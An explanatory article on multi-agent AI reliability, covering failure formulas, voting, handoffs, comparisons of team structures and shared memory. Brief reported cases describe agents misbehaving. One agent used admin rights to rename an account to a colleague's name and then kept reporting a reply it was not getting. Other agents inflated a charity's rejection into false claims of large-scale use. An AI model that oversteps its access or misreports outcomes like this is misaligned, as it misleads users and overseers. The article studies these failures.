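# The reliability of multi-agent AI systems: dividing roles, mutual checking and shared errors

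## Agents, tools, roles and the basic measures of reliability

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents whose outputs or actions affect one another, together with the tools and shared data stores they use. The agents may divide a task, pass results along, check each other's work, or all answer the same question so that a program can compare their answers. Developers build such systems mostly for jobs too large for a single agent, such as a change that touches many files in a software project or a search through several bodies of documents. Reliability here means the probability that the whole system does its job. It depends on the agents and on the connections between them, since a second agent can catch the first one's mistakes but can also introduce its own.

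For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent startups. They found that as of mid-2026 most organisations had several agents but had rarely set out to connect them. The main exception was coding products, in which one agent often starts others to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems sent a query through a series of stages, often with only one agent active at a time.

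### The agent and its tools

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce text. Reid and colleagues describe two layers of ordinary software around the model, the harness and the scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model writes a plan and requests an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. The scaffold supplies tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a code interpreter. Reid and colleagues argue that the loop makes the system an agent, because it lets the system try an approach, see the outcome and try another.

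*Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the term slightly differently. It calls a system an "agent" only if the model chooses the next step, and a "workflow" if code fixes the steps beforehand. Many real systems combine the two, with a fixed order of stages and an agent that acts freely within each one.

Tools determine what an agent can find out and what it can damage. A tool that fetches web pages lets the agent look something up instead of guessing from the model's training. A file or memory store keeps information that the model's input would have lost, whether or not that information is true. A test suite or a compiler returns a result that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment. Other tools change things outside the agent by sending messages, editing records or spending money.

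*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run in a simulated software company that shows what the last kind can do. An agent with administrator rights in the company chat had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name. Without administrator rights, the agent might well have failed at the task anyway, but it could not have altered the user directory.

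Small details of a tool's design can also affect reliability. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that start from the current folder) after the agent had moved out of the project's root directory. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

### Roles and arrangements

An agent's role is the job that its instructions and tools give it. Two agents in different roles may run on the same model, and copies of one design count as separate agents because each has its own context, the text that the model receives as input. The orchestrator assigns work to other agents and assembles their results. A worker carries out an assigned part. A checker accepts, rejects or corrects what another agent has produced, and an ordinary program can also fill this role. A handoff is the transfer of a result,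 an instruction or a piece of context between agents.

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a characteristic weakness of each role. An orchestrator becomes an information bottleneck because anything one worker discovers that another needs must pass through it, and critical details often drop out after several handoffs. Workers return condensed findings, so the orchestrator's context stays short but it doesn't see most of the underlying evidence. A checker told only to make sure the output is "good" will approve almost anything.

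*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a small pipeline that takes a chemical substance as input and returns its H-codes, the standard codes for the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. H225, for instance, marks a highly flammable liquid and vapour. A research agent finds the substance's page on the agency's website. A capture agent turns the page into images. A safety agent reads the images and returns the codes. The output counts as correct only if its codes match the agency's record exactly, so one missing code is a failure.

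The pipeline is a sequence in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. Developers choose this arrangement because it makes each step easier. Agents can also work in parallel on different parts of a task, which Anthropic calls "sectioning". For example, one agent might read the hazard section of a long page while another reads the storage advice, and a program then joins the two reports. Alternatively, agents can work in parallel on the same part and vote. Tunctürk and colleagues also tested voting. They gave the same page to three safety agents, which ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept each H-code that a majority reported.

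The vote is the only part of the system with redundancy, and it covers only its own stage. If the research agent opens the page for the wrong substance, three safety agents can read that page perfectly and still agree on the wrong codes. Tunctürk and colleagues make the general point that copies of the final agent cannot mask an error they all receive from an earlier stage.

### Faults, errors and failures

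Dependability engineering distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are almost interchangeable in everyday speech. The standard source is a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never cause a failure.

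Suppose the research agent's instructions leave out the step of comparing the identifier on the page with the identifier of the substance. This omission is a fault, and it stays dormant for most substances. Then somebody submits nicotine, the search also returns a page for one of nicotine's salts, and the agent picks the salt. The pipeline now holds the wrong page address, which is an error. The error leads to a failure, a wrong list for the user, only if the salt's H-codes differ from nicotine's; otherwise the output is still correct.

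Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When the research agent hands over the wrong address, that agent has failed, but for the capture agent the same event is an external fault because it arrives with the input. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which one component's failure becomes a fault for the next. The agent that finally produces the wrong output in a multi-agent system may therefore have done its own part correctly.

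Errors are harder to recognise in language-model agents than in conventional software. Wang and colleagues point out that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but for an agent an intact item can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. The address of the salt's page, for example, is valid, so no format check would reject it.

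### Probability of failure on demand and the operational profile

Software engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models. For a system that runs continuously, the period is a length of time. For a system that acts only when it receives a request, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one complete input drawn from real use. In the chemical pipeline, a demand is one substance, not one of the model or tool calls needed to process it.

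"Drawn from real use" is the important part of that definition. The operational profile is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that a system meets in use, and the same system can be reliable under one profile and poor under another. In the tests by Tunctürk and colleagues, the safety agent on Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on none of 18 runs with substances that have a single hazard statement, and on 7 of 69 runs with substances that have two or more. If 80% of real requests are of the harder kind, as the researchers assumed, these raw rates give a probability of failure on demand of about 0.08. If only 20% are, it is about 0.02. Nothing about the agent has changed between the two figures. (The rates themselves are shaky. The tests covered nine substances, about ten runs each, and all seven failures came from one substance.)

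Benchmark accuracy differs from reliability because it measures the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, whose mix may look nothing like real use. Safety also differs from reliability. A pipeline that often returns no answer is unreliable but may do little harm, whereas a reliable one is still dangerous if it leaves out a code for lethal toxicity for one substance in a thousand.

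A low probability of failure per demand can also mislead when there are many demands. If failures are independent, the probability of getting through N demands without one is (1 − q)ᴺ, where q is the probability of failure on demand. At q = 0.08, a user who looks up ten substances has a probability of about 0.43 of receiving no wrong lists, and so is more likely than not to receive at least one.

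### Two formulas

The same multiplication applies inside a single demand. For n steps that must all succeed, with reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the reliability of the sequence is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Engineers call this the series model, and it is old. A US Department of Defense (DoD) handbook for reliability managers traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German team behind the V-1 missile. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, the model assumes that every component fails independently of the others and that the first component failure brings down the system.

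Under this formula, the chance of success falls as a sequence gets longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a twenty-step sequence succeeds about 82% of the time and a hundred-step sequence about 37%. For a hundred-step sequence to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. The same formula applies when agents work on different parts at the same time and the final report needs every part, so working in parallel saves time but doesn't improve reliability.

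For a vote, take three agents that each fail with probability p, and suppose that the system fails when at least two of them fail. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The system's failure probability is therefore

F = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

At p = 0.1, the vote fails with probability 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, a little over a quarter as often as one agent. At p = 0.01, it fails about 0.03% of the time. The advantage shrinks as the agents get worse and vanishes at p = 0.5. Above that, the vote fails more often than a single agent. If three agents each fail 60% of the time, their vote fails about 65% of the time.

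If the agents have different failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃. On the substances with several hazard statements, the three safety agents in the chemical pipeline had raw failure rates of 0, 0.10 and 0.43. The formula gives a combined failure rate of about 0.043, which is much lower than the worst agent's but higher than the best agent's. This calculation is therefore worth doing before adding two weaker agents to a strong one.

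Reliability textbooks also describe a less demanding kind of redundancy, in which a system works as long as any one of its components works. Three agents that each fail independently with probability 0.1 would then all fail together only once in a thousand demands. But this requires a way to tell one right answer from two wrong ones. A test suite can sometimes do that for code. For a list of H-codes, usually the only thing that can do it is the record that the pipeline is supposed to find.

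The two formulas together show how much a vote can improve a pipeline. Suppose the research and capture agents each succeed 95% of the time and a single safety agent succeeds 90% of the time. The pipeline's probability of success is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81. Replacing the safety agent with a vote of three equally good ones raises that stage's probability of success to 0.972 and the pipeline's to about 0.88. This cuts the safety stage's failure rate by almost three quarters and the whole pipeline's by about a third.

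### Where agents depart from the assumptions

These results hold only if failures are independent, the rule that combines the answers never fails, and nobody corrects an error along the way. Agents can violate all of these conditions, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

A vote is less reliable when the agents' failures are dependent. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source can fail on the same inputs, and Reid and colleagues warn that many copies of one design can all repeat the same flaw. In the extreme case, where the three agents always fail together, the vote at p = 0.1 fails with probability 0.1, rather than the 0.028 it would have if their failures were independent.

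In a sequence, the steps of a run share a context, so an early mistake can cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them the agent kept repeating its own earlier mistakes. But if the average reliability of a step stays the same, a sequence succeeds more often when failures cluster, because they fall on fewer runs. If each of twenty steps is 99% reliable, the sequence succeeds 82% of the time when failures are independent and 99% of the time when they all fall in the same runs.

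*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the product formula directly. Its tasks are chains of dependent operations on software interfaces, and an agent can also attempt each segment of a chain alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of twenty segments. The observed rate was 72.7%. The formula was clearly too pessimistic for these agents under this grading, but part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check that its segments faced when attempted alone. The rest probably reflects real competence. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model" but expects runs to split into those that go well and those that derail badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

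It is easy to overlook the assumption that the combining rule never fails, because the rule is often a few lines of code that nobody thinks of as a component. Wang and colleagues found such a failure by accident in Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four workers. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator with an error message. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A voter that fails on some demands likewise sets a minimum failure rate that adding agents cannot lower.

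Agents differ most from the components the series model was designed for in that they can repair their own errors. A burnt-out resistor stays burnt out, but an agent can notice that it has typed into the wrong field and go back. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents that operated browsers and desktop programs. A trace is the record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. The agents repaired 725 of the errors, just over half, without outside help. They repaired 659 of 1,202 (55%) in one collection of tasks, but 66 of 201 (33%) in a second that covered only the web. The web traces contained no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs. The models were also older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so current agents may do better.

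The formula can also include repair. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the system corrects a share c of these errors before they matter, a sequence of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The share c corresponds to what Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique. With e = 0.01 and half the errors repaired, twenty steps succeed about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 61%. Without repair, the success rates are about 82% and 37%.

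We can't assume that half also applies to handoffs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced 15,882 faults into the communication between agents; 89.4% spread to the rest of the system and 80.2% ended in task failure. These were artificial faults in different systems, so the two studies don't measure the same thing. Still, agents may be better at undoing their own mistakes, whose effects they can see on the screen, than at questioning a plausible message from another agent.

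Agents can leave an error unrepaired even when there is evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot give a repair rate and does not conflict with the finding that agents fix about half of their errors. It does suggest that agents could in principle have fixed many of the errors they left unrepaired.

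## Deciding whether and how to divide a task among agents

Every division of a task creates handoffs, and agents may be worse at catching an error that arrives in a message than at repairing one of their own. Dividing a task is therefore worthwhile only if the team gains more from the division than it loses in the handoffs. To decide, a designer can first measure how well one agent does the whole job, then work out which parts are independent, count the handoffs a division would need, and choose a team structure. The designer can often stop after the first step because one agent already does the job well enough.

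### The single-agent baseline

The single-agent baseline is the result the best single agent gets with the same tools and compute as the multi-agent team. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) advises that one agent handles most business workflows well. Anthropic has also seen developers spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then get equivalent results by improving one agent's prompts. Presumably they had never given the single agent the same attention.

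A fair test of whether dividing a task helps should give the single agent and the team equal compute, which is hard to arrange. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts parallel agents to carry it out. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But Anthropic also reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as a chat, that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, and that token use explained 80% of the variance in results. The team probably used several times as many tokens as the single agent, so the 90.2% gain reflects both the division and the extra tokens. Dividing the search may still be a good way to use more tokens, since one agent can't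 read four times as much without running out of context.

When Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat the teams. The tasks were questions whose answers require chaining several facts. Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If an agent reads documents D and hands on a summary M, then for any answer A

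I(A; M) ≤ I(A; D)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary can't reveal more about the answer than the documents did. The argument favours the single agent only if that agent makes full use of everything in its context, which is doubtful when the context is very long.

A fair comparison also has to give single-agent and multi-agent systems the same tasks. In *AssetOpsBench*, a benchmark of industrial maintenance, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) attributes this to the mix of tasks. The single agents were given all the decisions about work orders, which took about 244,000 tokens each. The multi-agent runs took longer, at 203 seconds compared with 68 to 184 for the single-agent runs,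 so a comparison should report time as well as tokens.

### Independent parts

Two parts of a task are independent if two agents can each do one correctly without knowing what the other found or decided. Questions about a company's finances can often be divided this way, with one agent studying revenue while another studies costs. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft can't, because every action uses up materials, so an agent planning the third action needs to know what the second will leave in the inventory.

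Some dependences between subtasks are harder to see. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of cloning the game Flappy Bird. An orchestrator assigns the background to one agent and the bird to another. The first agent misreads its assignment and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Sending both agents the full task would prevent the misreading, but they could still choose clashing visual styles. Yan concludes that actions carry implicit decisions. Neither agent knows which of its decisions the other needs to hear about.

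Reading is easier to divide than writing, because two agents that search different archives may duplicate each other's work but cannot damage it, as two agents editing the same program can. If the designer can list the shared decisions in advance, such as a file format or a colour scheme, fixing them makes the parts independent. If those decisions only emerge during the work, one agent should probably keep both parts.

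### Counting the handoffs

In each round of work, an orchestrator sends assignments to w workers and receives w results, for a total of 2w handoffs. If every worker instead sends a message to every other worker, each round needs w(w − 1) handoffs. Both counts are 6 for three workers, but for ten workers they are 20 and 90.

Each handoff adds a step to the series model, with its own chance of losing something the receiver needs. Handoffs also use tokens. Anthropic says a multi-agent system usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for an equivalent task, because it copies context to several agents, exchanges messages and summarises results.

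*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total tokens kept rising past that point. A team of about eight therefore used the fewest tokens per agent, but a team of another size may use fewer in total or be more reliable.

### Four structures for a team

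The largest controlled comparison of team structures is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from Google and MIT. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which mostly had three working agents. The latest version of the study gives these averages, carried over unchanged from the first version:

| Structure | How the agents work | Turns per run | Success rate |
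|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one context | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work in parallel without messages; a last step combines their outputs | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with one another over several rounds | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns work, reviews it and assembles the result | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also message one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

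Kim and colleagues define coordination overhead as the percentage increase in turns over the single agent. The centralized team took 27.7 turns compared with the single agent's 7.2, an overhead of 285%, with no change in the average success rate.

The first version of the study covered 180 configurations: nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in all five structures, on four benchmarks. The latest adds two programming benchmarks and has 260 configurations. The prompts and tools were the same throughout. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

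| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a financial analyst | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office work through software tools | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
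| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |

On the financial questions, every team beat the single agent, the centralized one by 80.8% in relative terms. On PlanCraft, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The two benchmarks are about equally complex on the study's own scale (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty alone cannot explain the difference. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the structure of the tasks, since the financial questions split into parallel analyses, while each crafting step depends on the one before. On the two programming benchmarks, the differences are mostly noise, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark and each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

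Kim and colleagues meant to hold compute equal and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per run for all systems, but the match was loose. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of a token limit enforced during a run. Kim and colleagues' own figures for success per thousand tokens also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens in total as the single agent. The extra tokens make the teams' losses on PlanCraft more convincing and their gains on the financial questions somewhat less so.

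### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues concluded from these results, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once the single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a team can only gain on tasks that the single agent fails, while coordination adds overhead on all of them. When tested on 16 combinations of model and programming benchmark, the rule correctly predicted in 15 whether the best team would beat the single agent.

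The statistics behind the rule are weaker than that score suggests. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are far from 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term that makes additional agents less useful at high baselines was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term that remained significant (p = 0.004) shows only that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does better.

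There is also an artefact in comparing a gain with its own baseline. Suppose the single agent has an unlucky run and scores too low. Its measured baseline drops, and the team's measured gain over it rises by the same amount. Yang and Shi show that if the true slope of gain against capability is β, the measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences. With β = 0 and λ = 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2, and teams seem to lose their advantage as baselines rise even though they don't.

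Yang and Shi then tested the rule on agents that serve the customers of a simulated airline, shop and telecom company. In their team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a third agent advised on company policy, and only a database agent could use the tools. The team's token ceiling was four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used. The team did worse than a single agent on the same model in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In two combinations the single-agent baseline was clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. Without the ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

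Part of this loss came from a design fault. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools, and 13% of its orders to change a record named a tool that does not exist. Only a quarter of its orders went through unchanged. In a small trial when the orchestrator could see the definitions, 13 of 18 did, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. The result is therefore better evidence about the harm of separating a planner from its tools than about teams in general, though it does show that a low baseline does not guarantee a gain.

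Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the best structure for a task. It was correct in 87% of held-out cases from the benchmarks used to fit it, but the share of variance it explains fell from 51% in the first version to 37% in the latest. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid structure would do best, but another team structure did better each time. Testing different structures on one's own tasks is a safer way to choose.

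### What "error amplification" measures

The study's most quoted figures are its error amplification factors: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized, compared with 1 for a single agent. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary on Google's research blog, describes the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. On this reading, independent agents let errors cascade and an orchestrator stops most of them.

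The arithmetic does not allow that reading. The first version of the study defined amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. With the average success rates in the study, an independent team scores

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

A factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of these failure rates, because even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534, or about 1.87.

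Kim and colleagues separate two measures in the latest version of their paper. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates, which lies between about 1.1 and 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the trace-level measure, which is estimated from the tokens in recorded runs and reflects extra work. They assign each structure one fixed value and apply it to all six benchmarks.

Showing that errors spread would require tracing particular errors from one message to the next, as *When Messages Go Wrong* did with artificial faults, and neither measure does this. Agents in an independent team send each other no messages, so they can't pass on mistakes, although a mistake can survive into the combined answer. The first version also reported that amplification did more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but this effect is not statistically significant in the latest version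 (p = 0.33).

The same study's results on factual errors are more useful. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer on average and 31.4% fewer on the financial questions. Exchanging and reviewing results does seem to remove some errors, but the effect is far smaller than one would expect from the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

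### Two experiments with large teams

Most of the teams in the scaling study had three or four agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger teams working on two tasks, only one of which divides easily.

The first task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. Anthropic also ran agents in the usual way, each assigned a section of code and with no contact with the others. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21.

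The coordinating agents also used 27 million tokens against 6.5 million. That still leaves them with about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of their flaws lay outside the core directories, where the separate agents had orders to look. Within those directories the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Much of the advantage therefore came from the freedom to search wherever flaws were easy to find, and a designer could grant that freedom to agents that never communicate. Anthropic did not run that version, so the contribution of the forum remains unknown. (The agents did build their own tools and specialise in kinds of flaw, which may have helped.)

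The 45 coordinating agents and the separate agents together found 275 flaws, but only 12 were found by both groups. The separate agents found 9 that the coordinating agents had missed. In a search like this, where missing a flaw is the main failure, using both methods can be more useful than using only the better one.

In the second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Parts of a game depend on one another much more than flaws do. Anthropic tried three prompts for organising the work. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams (core programming, artistic direction, play testing), and the third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Every game was bad, with an incomprehensible interface and a pace no human could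 follow. Any benefit from better organisation would be hard to detect among games this poor, so the experiment is weak evidence against roles in general. It suggests that job titles alone don't make a group of agents work well together.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. Agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which only take effect once somebody merges them. In groups of 80, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because they stayed out of each other's files. The median agent wrote nearly all of the code in the files it worked on. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged a large share of their pull requests while also writing files together. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5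 had about the same number of conflicts, so counting conflicts alone would not have revealed this difference in cooperation.

### One full context or several separate ones

Developers have debated these choices in public since June 2025, when Yan argued for using a single agent. Yan asks designers to rule out, by default, any structure in which agents act without the full record of what the others have done. Agents need more than the original task description because their understanding of a task also comes from the conversation with the user and from what their tools returned. The simplest design that meets this requirement is one agent working through the task in order. If the record becomes too long for the agent's context window, a second model can compress it into the key decisions and events, although Yan warns that this is hard to do well.

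A day later Anthropic described its research system and argued for separate contexts. In open-ended research, nobody knows at the start which leads will matter, and parallel agents can each follow one without filling a shared context with pages that only one of them needs. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, compared the two posts and found that both are mainly about giving each agent the right context.

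By April 2026, Yan had partly changed position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now runs several agents on one task but lets only one of them write. The others search, advise or review. Cognition found that its reviewing agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that had written the code. Yan attributes this mainly to models making worse decisions as their context grows. After hours of work, a coding agent's context contains a lot of material that a reviewer doesn't need. Cognition has also started to let a manager agent divide larger projects among other agents. Yan still calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

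The remaining disagreement is over whether more information is lost in handoffs between agents or overlooked by a single agent working in a long context. The answer depends on the length of the task and on the model, and it can change with each new release. Yan's evidence comes from one company's experience with its own product, without a controlled comparison, and concerns programming, where implicit decisions are common. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from search, so both may be right about their own kind of task.

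A specialist agent can differ from a general one in its context, its tools or its underlying model. The evidence on mixing models is divided. Cognition reports gains from having Claude and GPT models work together, assigning each sub-task to whichever is better at it. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The mixed teams mostly paired a strong model with a weaker one, so these results provide little evidence about combining two strong models that are good at different things.

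### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer wants to automate the hazard labels for its cleaning products. Each product has twelve ingredients. The system must look up each ingredient's H-codes, then classify the mixture from those codes and the ingredients' concentrations. A label counts as correct only if everything on it is correct.

The manufacturer first runs one agent on 100 past products with known labels, and it gets 70 right. The traces show that all twelve look-ups were correct for 80 products, and that the agent classified 70 of those 80 mixtures correctly. Most look-up errors occur on the last few ingredients, when the context is already full of web pages. Under the 45% rule, a baseline of 70% is a reason not to use a team, but the rule is too uncertain to settle the matter.

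The look-ups are independent, since the record for ethanol doesn't depend on the record for ammonia, but the classification depends on all of them. So only the look-ups are worth dividing. Suppose a trial shows that agents with short contexts get all twelve look-ups right for 95% of products. If the classification step is unchanged and no handoff fails, the success rate would rise to 0.95 × 0.875, or about 83%.

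One worker per ingredient requires 24 handoffs, and the whole gain disappears once about one handoff in 140 goes wrong. Three workers with four ingredients each require 6 handoffs, and the gain lasts until about one in 35 goes wrong. If three workers do the look-ups about as well as twelve, the manufacturer should use three.

The workers have nothing to discuss, so a decentralized or hybrid team would add unnecessary messages. An orchestrator isn't needed either, because a short program can hand out the ingredients and collect the codes in a fixed format. That leaves the independent structure for the look-ups. One agent then sees all the codes and concentrations and does the classification.

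The last step is to compare this design with the single agent on the same 100 products, giving each the same number of tokens. The single agent could use some of its tokens to clear its context after every few look-ups, which might fix much of the problem without a team. Suppose the team alone gets 15 labels right and the single agent alone gets 5 right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the manufacturer would have fairly good grounds for dividing the look-ups. If the split is 9 to 6, it should keep the single agent.

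## Sharing observations and memory between agents

A group of agents can observe more than a single agent because its members can look in several places at once. Whether this improves the group's decisions depends on how many of those observations reach the deciding agent intact.

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, studied the same problem in an airliner in his 1995 article *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. As the plane slows down to land, the pilots extend panels on the wings, and each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. The pilots look up these speeds on a card for the current weight and set small markers at them on the airspeed dials, so they only have to compare the needle with a marker instead of memorising the speeds. Hutchins treated the pilots, cards and dials as a single memory system, an approach known as distributed cognition. UC San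 Diego's reading guide to the article lists redundant processing as a source of the system's robustness. For example, each pilot has a dial, so one can notice that the other has misplaced a marker. But if the crew starts from the wrong weight, the markers on both dials will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

A simple formula shows how a group can lose its advantage. Suppose that each of n agents notices a certain fact with probability p, and that an agent that has noticed it passes it on in usable form with probability s. If the agents are independent, the fact reaches the decision with probability

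1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If four agents each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a fact, at least one notices it 87% of the time. But if each agent that notices the fact has only a 30% chance of sharing it, the fact reaches the decision 40% of the time, which is no better than one agent working alone.

### Where observations get lost

A tool can fail without reporting an error. For example, a worker agent looking up an ingredient for a hazard label may get an empty list from its search tool, either because the record lists no hazards or because the page hadn't finished loading. The worker reports "no hazard codes found", which is accurate in both cases, and the agent that classifies the mixture treats the ingredient as harmless. The tool's designer can prevent this by making the tool return a different reply in each case. A wrong result that looks normal is harder to catch, because detecting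 it requires checking a second source.

An agent can also misread a correct result, and later agents then inherit the misreading. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes a case from the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. The agents had built a web page that checks people's eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents took it as a sign that their page was useful and wrote this into memory as a point to include in all later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the page to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Rereading the original email would have exposed the error, but the agents were working from the memory entry.

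Summaries can lose information even when no agent misreads anything. After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and condenses the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich observes that the summaries keep conclusions but leave out the doubts and reasons behind them. Within a session, agents often check a doubtful claim against their action logs, but after several rounds of summarising, an agent starts the next session with only the conclusion and treats it as settled.

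### Facts that nobody presses

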